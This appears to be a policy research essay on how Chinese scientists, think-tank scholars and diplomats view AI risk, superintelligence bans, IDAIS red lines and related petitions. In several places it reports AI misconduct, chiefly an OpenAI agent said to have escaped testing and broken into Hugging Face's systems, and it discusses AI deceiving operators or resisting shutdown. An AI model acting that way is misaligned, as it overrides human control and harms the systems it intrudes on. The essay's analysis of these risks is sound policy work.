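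Fu blamed Washington for the lack of cooperation, saying that American efforts to block China's technological progress had created ill will. She listed geopolitical interference as a safety concern, alongside the risks of developing and using AI. A reader could easily conclude that the United States must lift its restrictions before the two countries can control AI together.

History doesn't support that condition, and Fu's later writing includes a counterexample. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an English essay written after September 2025, she recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control and verification during the Cold War. They did so while they were still enemies and the West was restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

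Most of the essay discusses *The Age of AI*, a book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Fu reports their view that nobody can or should halt technological development, and doesn't object to it. She also passes on their warning that AI weapons are harder to verify than nuclear ones, because people can develop the software on any networked computer. This is a serious obstacle to banning a small military program, but a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence, at least while training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres. Fu doesn't discuss such a ban. She concludes that "humanity will pay the price" if the two powers fail to cooperate.

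In Paris, Fu also defended open-source AI. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just drawn worldwide attention with such a model. Fu accepted that openness carried risks but said it helped people find and fix safety flaws in time. She found the complete opacity of some large companies' models more worrying.

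Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, replied on the same panel that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to find. This account comes from CISS, Fu's own centre, which had an interest in recording his concession.

Both can be right. Outsiders can examine an open model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. But if they find a dangerous flaw, a company can correct or withdraw a closed model, while nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Openness therefore makes more sense for a model that can do limited harm than for one that might escape human control.

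In a later essay, Fu gives another reason for supporting open models: they help restrain monopolies. This argument is about who holds power over AI, and it could justify publishing a model even if that made the model more dangerous.

### Xiao Qian on dangers that China and the United States share

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, made a more practical case for cooperation in May 2026, shortly before President Trump visited Beijing. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), she argued that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone, and named cyberattacks and biological misuse as the most pressing. She also said that Chinese and American experts were already discussing loss of control in Track 2 dialogues.

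Unlike Xiao, Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the dangers as existential. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) argues that AI systems whose goals differ from human ones could threaten humanity's existence, and that both countries therefore have a strong interest in assessing the risk together.

Xiao writes that as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an AI program from one country accidentally damaged another's power grid during a crisis, the second government might have only hours to decide whether to retaliate, and its distrust would push it towards the worst interpretation. This could happen without superintelligence, so even a leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has reason to prevent it.

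Xiao (2026) developed the idea in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in *Foreign Policy* on 31 August 2026. She proposed that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI incidents, which could later grow into a full system of crisis communication. She also suggested a joint technical group to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. She thought the clearest opportunity for early cooperation was in stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, and that the governments might most easily show goodwill on less politically sensitive matters, such as protecting children and helping workers adapt.

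In her essay, she says that Washington talks about shared risks while expanding sanctions, and that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the official AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed to start.

Xiao also cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. She writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. If so, the incident supports Fu's side of her argument with Bengio, because the defenders could use a foreign model without asking its maker for access.

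Scholars who share Xiao's concerns don't necessarily favour prohibitions. In a Chinese-language essay for CISS's June 2026 collection on AI in China and the United States, her colleague Sun Chenghao lists AI agents that escape control among the two countries' common problems. But he calls it unrealistic to ban AI completely from nuclear command systems. He wants humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he wants to negotiate further red lines.

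### What the heads of AI laboratories say

DeepSeek remains committed to building AGI, but Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, another leading Chinese company (now called Z.ai), has reportedly backed a conditional ban on superintelligence. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, names him among the signatories of the 2025 petition. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had recently discussed AGI in public and emphasised long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She doesn't quote either man, so her essay is weak evidence of what they would do if an evaluation showed that a model was unsafe.

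In September 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, described Zhipu's release of its GLM-5.3 model as "staged". In a staged release, a developer gives some users access first and can look for problems before giving access to others. That is a step towards caution for a company known for open models, though a staged release still eventually makes the model available to more people.

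Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave a clearer picture of the company's position in November 2025. According to DIGITIMES, he said that technology companies would have to become "protectors" of society, but he thought a slowdown unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it". He also suggested judging the AI revolution by whether it could replace most human work. Chen doesn't run DeepSeek, but his remarks show a problem with relying on its leaders' sense of responsibility, since the profits that make a slowdown unlikely would also tempt the companies expected to protect society.

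The heads of two state-backed laboratories have written and spoken much more about advanced AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of mostly Chinese-language sources by the newsletter Logogram, tracks their statements over several years.

As early as 2015, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people and help them overcome their physical limits, but admitted it might be a devil instead of an angel. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI, including models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that people cannot control. Logogram finds the paper's reasoning confused in places. The paper uses "consciousness" for both a desirable ability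 to learn efficiently and a dangerous ability to evade control.

Huang backed a pause on the largest models in 2023, but in mid-2025 he told an interviewer that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. This makes sense for hacking, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair weaknesses. It works less well for superintelligence, because a shield strong enough to stop one might have to be another AI just as powerful, which people would then have to trust. According to Logogram, Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

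Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has backed his statements with more resources. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Taken literally, the rule would require developers to hold back a more capable model until safety research caught up, which is close to the reasoning behind a conditional ban. But capability and safety have no common unit, so anyone can make the line 45 degrees by choosing a convenient scale.

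Zhou and his colleagues describe three levels of safety technique. At the lowest, developers train a model to behave approximately as they want. At the next, they can examine and change what it is doing. At the highest, the model reflects on its own actions and values. Logogram judges the laboratory's work on testing for dangerous capabilities to be some of China's best, but the three levels are more a list of research areas than a plan for making AGI safe.

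Another laboratory director, Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab, sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI with Song Haitao. It is unclear whether they, or Zhang Linghan of the earlier UN advisory body, share Zeng Yi's fear of superintelligence.

### The case against worrying about superintelligence

Zhang Bo helped to found AI research in China in the late 1970s. In a speech at an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, and about harms such as biased algorithms and fraud with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. Logogram quotes him as calling the problem "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern".

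Regulators have limited time, and courts can already identify the victims of a deepfake fraud and learn whether a rule against it works. They would have nothing to measure under a rule against superintelligence until somebody nearly built one. Businesspeople in the security industry also prioritize present risks. Qi Xiangdong, a political adviser who chairs the cybersecurity company QAX, told a summit in Fuzhou in April 2025 that relying too much on AI for decisions could expose users to hackers, according to The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China's DeepSeek craze* (2025). Qi has a commercial interest in present dangers, as does Zhang, who is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

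Zhang's observation can also support the opposite conclusion, because if people lose control of simple systems, they have less reason to expect to keep control of much more capable ones. He also sees a tension between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. Methods that make today's models more predictable might also help with later ones, so governments may not always have to choose between the two dangers.

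Other scholars doubt that the danger is near. An undated text on the website of AIR, an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, estimated after the release of ChatGPT that true AGI might be ten or even twenty years away. Huang has repeatedly suggested a date of about 2045. Older forecasts deserve less weight, and Yao said in 2025 that progress was faster than expected. If solving the safety problem takes decades, as Zeng has suggested it may, preparation is worthwhile even if the 2045 forecast is correct.

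In CISS's collection, Lu Chuanying, a political scientist at Tongji University, says it remains highly uncertain whether anyone will achieve AGI, and he contrasts two ways of pursuing it. He says the United States treats AGI as a finishing line that a few companies will reach by building ever larger models, while China spreads AI through factories, cities and public services and treats general intelligence as infrastructure that it will build gradually.

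If Lu is right, a treaty against superintelligence would address an American project more than a Chinese one. But he overstates the contrast between the two countries. DeepSeek is pursuing AGI, and Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to the best American systems. A Chinese company could build a dangerously capable model even if the state's plans dealt only with factories.

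Dong Ting, also of CISS, questions the motives behind the warnings. In an English article for *China Daily* in September 2025, which CISS republished, Dong argued that countries now compete over the definition of AI risk. Scientists can measure a nuclear blast or the warming of the climate, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest danger is mass unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something people haven't thought of yet. According to Dong, Americans stress "existential risks" from "frontier models", and this emphasis directs attention to Silicon Valley.

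This argument is somewhat persuasive. Whoever defines the danger also influences which experts governments consult, which models they restrict and which tests companies must pass. If the danger lies only in the most powerful models, any solution will need the countries and companies that already have them, and those that are behind may have to stay behind. A Chinese official can understand the science and still suspect that a safety rule is another way to contain China.

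But a warning can be true even if it is useful to American companies, and many of the people who give this one, including Yao and Zeng, have no American company to promote. The US government's recent priorities don't fit Dong's description well either. Xiao says the two AI security documents that the Trump administration issued in June 2026 concentrate on cyberattacks, infrastructure, military uses and malicious users.

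A commentary in Asia Times presents the difference as cultural. It describes the people calling for a ban or moratorium as mostly Western, and says Chinese discourse treats AI mainly as a tool for progress under careful governance. But Chinese scholars have developed their own ways of thinking about superintelligence. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai discuss it in the Chinese edition of their report on AI ethics, published by the university's CGAIG research centre. They propose ethical contracts between humans and robots. If the two sides' norms clashed, the system would suspend the matter and people would settle it through discussion.

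The Fudan scholars connect the risk of superintelligence with *shengcunlun* (生存论), a philosophical term for the study of human existence. A translator might call this "existential risk", which English readers would take to mean extinction. The Chinese term also suggests a change in what it means to live as a human being. Their proposal works only if a superintelligence keeps its contracts, and Yao's warning about deception is a reason to doubt that it would.

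### How common is each view?

These statements show that Chinese experts disagree, but not how many people hold each view. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The group has since gained influence, but that doesn't mean most researchers agree with it. People who speak at conferences or write for newspapers aren't a random sample of Chinese scientists, and foreign newsletters choose the remarks that interest their readers.

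Logogram considers whether Chinese experts talk about safety mainly to impress foreigners, and finds this unlikely because most of the statements it studied were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. The people in this section have addressed more varied audiences:

| Speaker | Date and occasion | Language of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | 2022, conference speech in Wuzhen | Chinese |
| Fu Ying | February 2025, side event in Paris | English |
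| Qi Xiangdong | April 2025, summit in Fuzhou | Chinese, then English |
| Huang Tiejun | Mid-2025, interview | Chinese |
| Andrew Yao | July 2025, interview in Shanghai | English report |
| Dong Ting | September 2025, *China Daily* article | English |
| Xiao Qian | May 2026, essay | English and Chinese |
| Lu Chuanying | June 2026, essay collection | Chinese |

Logogram's argument works well for Huang and Zhang but less well for Fu and Dong, whose English texts are partly attempts to influence foreign opinion. Xiao's May essay can be checked against the Chinese version in CISS's collection, which keeps both the reference to loss of control and the claim that some risks are too large for one country.

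The closest thing to evidence about a wider audience is Calvin Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which finds that Chinese technology media have received Western essays on AI safety surprisingly well. In January 2026, for example, the influential WeChat account AI Era published an earnest summary of a long warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, one day after the warning appeared. This shows that Chinese readers can easily find such arguments, but not that they believe them, since a dramatic warning from a famous executive will also attract readers who disagree with it.

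Censorship makes silence hard to interpret. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that people in China can discuss job losses and scams caused by AI, especially if they present their concerns as part of responsible governance, but that open protest against state surveillance is dangerous. Superintelligence is evidently a permitted subject, because a commentator from the *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about it and China Daily printed excerpts in February 2026. Even so, a scientist who thought the government's plans for AI were reckless would have good reason to keep quiet. A reliable estimate of scientists' views would need an anonymous survey that defined superintelligence and asked separate questions about its likelihood, timing and danger.

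## Which calls for bans, pauses and red lines have Chinese researchers signed?

Prominent Chinese scientists have signed appeals for a six-month pause, for red lines and for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Their influence over the wording was greatest at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists write statements together. Those statements mostly ask for red lines and proof of safety while development continues.

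The table lists the main texts by date. The last column includes people only if an organiser, their own institution or a named publication has reported that they signed, so most entries may be incomplete.

| Text | What it would forbid or require | How long it would last | Who would check | Confirmed Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Outside experts, with governments stepping in if laboratories refused | Zeng Yi |
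| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Forbids nothing | No term | Nobody | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhan Xianyuan |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Registration and audits of advanced systems; shutdown of any that cross red lines | No end date | Governments and independent auditors | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng Yi |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, including one on self-improvement | No end date | National regulators, with international audits | Fu Ying |
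| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | No deployment of very capable models without a strong case that they are safe | Until the developer makes the case | Independent auditors | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, and red lines that others can verify | No end date | A body linking national safety authorities | Fu Ying |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Red lines for governments to agree by the end of 2026 | No end date | Governments, which would have to create the means of enforcement | None |
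| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Andrew Yao, Zhang Peng, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Cooperation between states against AI-enabled attacks | No term | States | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing development later, if necessary | No term | An international effort with American support | None |

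### The two appeals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for the pause to be public and verifiable. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. But the rules didn't have to pass any test before training resumed, so a company could have claimed to comply after waiting six months, even if it had learned nothing.

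The Future of Life Institute's *Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatories. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi was one of them. The number of Chinese signatories is unknown, because Zeng's centre reported only that "some Chinese professionals" had signed.

The centre also surveyed opinion inside China. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) gives the results of an anonymous online questionnaire that 566 people had answered by 4 April 2023:

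- 27% supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models.
- 31% opposed a pause.
- 30% didn't believe that a pause would work.

In answer to a separate question, 91% said an ethics, safety and governance framework should be compulsory for every large model used in social services, as did 81% of the people who worked on such models. An online questionnaire tends to reach people who are already interested, and 92% of these respondents had heard of giant AI models beforehand, so the percentages don't describe the Chinese public or Chinese researchers as a whole. Comparing the two answers is more informative than either figure, because the same people gave both, and they were nearly three times as likely to want binding rules as to want a pause.

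In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify how to do this, which helps explain why the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could sign it while their companies kept developing AI. Signing it is evidence that someone took the danger seriously, but not that they wanted AI development to stop.

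This is the only petition for which the Chinese share can be counted. Three of the more than 370 signatories, or less than 1%, were Chinese experts, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). They were Zeng and two researchers from Tsinghua University, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan. All three are on the Center for AI Safety's published list.

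### What Chinese and Western scientists wrote together

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and some of them signed a statement. Tsinghua AIR names eight signatories, four of them Chinese, though it may have picked the names that Chinese readers would recognise.

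The Oxford signatories said governments, especially those leading in AI, had a responsibility to restrain reckless competition. They called for mandatory registration and independent audits of advanced systems, and for procedures to shut a system down quickly. They also wanted developers to spend about a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Five months later in Beijing, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Nor should a system consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other red lines.

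The red line on self-improvement matters most for superintelligence, though it doesn't mention superintelligence. Many researchers expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, and requiring a person to approve each step would slow that process and give people a chance to stop it. But a company could still approve every step, or reach superintelligence through human research alone, without crossing the line.

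Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the Beijing statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of participants on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, records that she also signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

In Venice the participants described AI safety as a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They also said that scientists had not yet developed the means to control very advanced AI. Their main practical proposal was to require developers to make a convincing case that any model above certain capability thresholds is safe before deploying it. Like the 2025 petition, this puts the burden of proof on developers, but at a later stage. A company could still build a dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory, which offers little protection if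 the model can escape.

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 again called for red lines and added that they should be specific enough for others to verify. Two months later, during the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but left them to choose the lines. No Chinese signature on the Global Call has been firmly confirmed. The idea closely resembles what Chinese scientists had agreed to in Beijing, but their signatures on that earlier text are not evidence that they signed the Global Call.

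The most recent IDAIS statement, from London in April 2026, focuses on people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the signatories, who included Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they also warned that non-state actors with limited technical skills might be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year.

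Xiao Qian and other Chinese advocates of cooperation also put misuse first, since neither government wants criminals to have such weapons. The London statement is therefore easier for officials to act on than the Beijing one. It is also further from a restriction on superintelligence, because a state could comply with it fully while its companies kept building more powerful systems.

### Who signed the Statement on Superintelligence?

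The Future of Life Institute launched the petition on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most of the signatories are members of the public, so the total is weak evidence of scientific opinion. The share of signatories who are Chinese isn't known.

Andrew Yao's signature is the best documented of the Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists him with Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and also Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

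There is less evidence for Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Zeng has attributed the statement to Xue and himself, but the institute's newsletter and press release mention neither man. MIRI lists Zeng as a signatory of both 2023 appeals but not of this petition. China Daily, introducing excerpts from a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with Zeng, wrote that "some scientists" supported the petition but didn't include him among them.

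Zeng's statement is good evidence that he signed, particularly since he told Senator Sanders that he had called for superintelligence to stop. It is weaker evidence that Xue signed, because Xue said nothing about superintelligence at the same event and later left open whether even a pause could work. Checking the full list for Xue's name would confirm whether he signed.

Only one signature from the head of a Chinese AI company has been widely noticed. The institute's newsletter lists a "Peng Zhang" among AI company executives but doesn't name his company. DIGITIMES identifies him as Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. That is plausible, since Zhipu is one of China's best-known AI companies, but Zhang is a very common surname.

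If Zhang Peng did sign the petition, his signature may restrict Zhipu less than it seems to. Shortly before the petition appeared, he said that superintelligence might be available by 2030 but would probably surpass humans only in some respects, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. Such a system would fall outside the petition's definition of superintelligence, so he could support the prohibition and still build it.

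None of the confirmed Chinese signatories of these texts is a serving government official. Fu Ying has left office. The Carnegie Endowment calls Xue an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The person closest to a ministry may be Hu Naying, whom IDAIS lists with its Shanghai meeting. She works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but that doesn't make her the ministry's representative.

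### What would end the prohibition?

The petition calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The petition's prohibition would continue until the people who want to build superintelligence had persuaded both scientists and the public. A pause, by contrast, ends by itself unless somebody extends it, so the people who want more time have to argue for it. No amount of evidence could lift a permanent ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". *Superintelligence development* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, describes the proposed prohibition as temporary.

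The phrase "not lifted before" makes scientific consensus and public support necessary for lifting the prohibition, but governments could keep it in place even if developers had met both conditions.

Scientists must also agree that the work *will* be done safely, which is harder to establish than that it *can* be. One laboratory might discover a safe method, and a rival might ignore it because it was slow or expensive. To meet the condition as written, scientists would need to trust the companies and their regulators as well as the method.

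The altruistic superintelligence that Zeng hopes for might treat people very well and still be beyond their control. It would then fail the "controllably" test in a petition that he says he supports.

Signatories differ on how demanding the safety condition is. Russell wants "adequate safety measures". Bengio says scientists must work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone uses it maliciously. Developers might meet Russell's standard by reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as aircraft manufacturers do. Bengio's standard sounds closer to the perfect safety that Zeng considers unachievable, and requiring that would make the ban permanent in practice.

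The petition doesn't say what evidence would count. A reasonable case for lifting the prohibition might be built up as follows:

1. Researchers develop a theory of how a particular design behaves as it becomes more capable. Without one, tests on weaker systems show little about stronger ones.
2. They publish predictions about the next, more capable system before anyone trains it, and the predictions repeatedly prove correct.
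3. Independent teams, including some from rival countries, try to make each system deceive its operators, escape or resist being shut down. They fail even when they can examine its internal workings.
4. An anonymous survey of researchers, or a report by an international scientific body, finds that most specialists accept the results, including many who began as critics.

The condition isn't circular, because it could be met without first building a superintelligence. But people would still have to extrapolate from the strongest system tested to a superintelligence. Because of the deception Yao warned about, theory and inspection of a system's internal workings would matter more than a long record of good behaviour.

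The UN's new scientific panel could report on whether researchers agree, but the decision to lift the prohibition would rest with governments.

Public support would be harder to establish, because the petition doesn't specify which public has to give it. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the petition, 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. No comparable poll exists for China, where the 2023 questionnaire asked a small group about a different proposal. The Chinese government could also announce that the public supported its decision without letting opponents campaign against it.

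Even a willing government would struggle to decide when the prohibition applied. Developers usually find out what a model can do only after training it, when they may already have broken the rule. A workable law would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power a company plans to use. It would also need a settled definition. The petition defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the wording in the press release is "most". Under the press release's definition, the prohibition would apply considerably sooner and might cover systems that companies such as Zhipu expect to build within a few years.

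### Appeals since the petition

In March 2026 a group of AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of state and government published an appeal through The Elders, an organisation of former leaders. They urged governments to regulate AI, citing concerns that included military use, surveillance and the environment, and wrote that AI is here to stay. The appeal has a Chinese version, so its organisers wanted Chinese readers, but that does not mean any Chinese scientist signed it.

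*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories all worked for leading AI companies and feared that AI might soon automate its own research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for controlling the speed of that research. The letter had 1,224 signatories when the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He stresses that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one.

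The letter has no confirmed signatory from a Chinese company. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* names seven employers, six American and one French (Mistral). A Chinese surname on the list doesn't reliably indicate a Chinese employer. Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song both signed, for example, but work for Meta.

Joining them would have been awkward for an engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba. The letter is addressed to the US government, which restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a Chinese employee who signed it would be asking a rival government to help set the pace of their work. The absence of Chinese names is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese engineers disagree with the letter.

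The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, even though he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

### Are these appeals mostly Western?

American nonprofits launched both of the 2023 appeals and the Statement on Superintelligence. A few well-known Tsinghua researchers signed, but Chinese signatories make up less than 1% of the total in the only case where their share can be counted.

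Chinese scientists have also helped to write joint statements through IDAIS. Two of its four founders work at Tsinghua, and its participants agreed on their red lines in Beijing a year and a half before the Global Call. Western organisations, including the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, have helped to run the meetings. But unlike people who sign a finished petition, scientists who help to draft a statement can remove sentences they don't accept.

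The strongest example is a May 2024 paper in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which says governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable models that show worrying abilities until adequate protections are ready. Its roughly 25 authors include Bengio, Hinton and at least three people from Tsinghua (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan), according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

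That is a conditional halt, which is narrower than the petition's demand. A government would act only after seeing signs of danger, whereas the petition would forbid the work from the start. Xue's authorship of the proposal is also much better documented than his signature on the petition.

Zeng has also raised such warnings in a report for the World Internet Conference, which is organised by a state agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China. He led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 experts from Chinese and international institutions contributed. *AI Safety in China #24* says the report covers loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and warns of risks to "even human survival". The report proposes a global framework for safety and governance.

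## What do Chinese diplomats mean when they call AI a possible "Pandora's Box"?

When Chinese officials compare AI to Pandora's box, they mean it could do great harm if countries compete recklessly and fail to agree on shared rules. At least three have made the comparison in public: Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, Ambassador to the United States Xie Feng, and Ambassador to Russia Zhang Hanhui. When they did so, none of them mentioned superintelligence or asked anyone to stop developing AI.

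### Who used the phrase, and where

Ding used the phrase first, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. In the English version that MIRI quotes, he warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe danger that people ignore. He wanted countries to write robust rules through the United Nations so that AI would become "an 'Ali Baba's treasure cave' instead of a 'Pandora's Box.'"

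Xie used the Pandora's box and gray rhino metaphors again five weeks later, in a video address to a conference organised by students at Duke University and the University of North Carolina. Xie (2025), in *Consolidate the foundation and build more bridges to secure new progress*, said that "emerging high technology like AI could open 'Pandora's box'" and that unchecked global competition could bring "gray rhinos". He gave no example of what might come out of the box. He had just said that the world didn't need a "technological blockade", evidently a reference to American restrictions. He then recalled that China and the United States had co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN in 2024, and asked both countries to promote AI for good and improve global governance.

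The remark doesn't look like a carefully planned warning. It was one sentence in a speech to just over 150 people that also covered tariffs, fentanyl, pandas and Taiwan. The embassy's summary, *Chinese Ambassador to the United States Xie Feng Delivers Remarks* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), includes the passage on Taiwan but omits AI. A China Daily writer did notice the AI passage, but picked out Xie's pun on DeepSeek, a call for "deep seeking" instead of a blockade.

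Zhang Hanhui told the Russian state news agency TASS in August 2025 that China was ready to work with other countries to prevent the militarisation of AI. According to TASS's *AI should be Aladdin's lamp, not Pandora's box*, he said the aim was for AI to become an Aladdin's lamp that improves people's lives, "not the key to Pandora's box".

Chinese diplomats have also made similar points without the phrase. Xie didn't use it in a long interview with the American magazine *Newsweek* in May 2026, and reports of his second *Newsweek* interview, in September, quote him using other images. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts. A report of the speech on the Egyptian news site El Balad doesn't quote him mentioning Pandora.

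We can learn little from the phrase alone about how worried a speaker is. *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* (Mayor, 2018) observed that somebody almost always brings up the myth when people discuss AI. By January 2024 the phrase was familiar enough in China for a China Daily language column, *Pandora's Box?* (2024), to explain "AI is a Pandora's box" to learners of English. The column said the sentence means only that a lot of bad things may happen if people apply AI in the wrong way.

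### What the treasure cave and the lamp add

In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and releases evils that nobody can put back. The obvious lesson is to leave it shut. Applied to superintelligence, that lesson would support a ban, because a single mistake could be impossible to reverse.

Ding changed the lesson by adding the treasure cave. Ali Baba grows rich because he learns the password and goes in, so a listener who hears both stories will ask how to open AI safely, not whether to open it. Ding's argument runs roughly as follows:

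1. AI could bring either wealth or disaster, depending on how governments manage it.
2. Governments manage it badly when they fear falling behind, because a country that waits for safety rules may lose ground to one that doesn't.
3. Rules that apply to every country would reduce this fear.
4. The UN should be at the centre of the rule-making, because nearly every country belongs to it and it has experience with other dangerous technologies.

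The second step is implied, but the argument depends on it. The newsletter Geopolitechs gives more detail on the fourth step, reporting that Ding said the UN's role in nuclear and biological security offered valuable lessons.

Those lessons differ. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons, while the other members give them up and accept inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids all its members to develop biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A superintelligence treaty modeled on the nuclear one might let a few powers build it under supervision. One modeled on the biological one would ban it for all members, but nobody would check whether they obeyed. Ding didn't say which he had in mind. Chinese diplomats would probably object to the nuclear model if it left China out, since Xie told *Newsweek* in May 2026 that China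 opposes turning AI into "a game of only a few countries and the wealthy".

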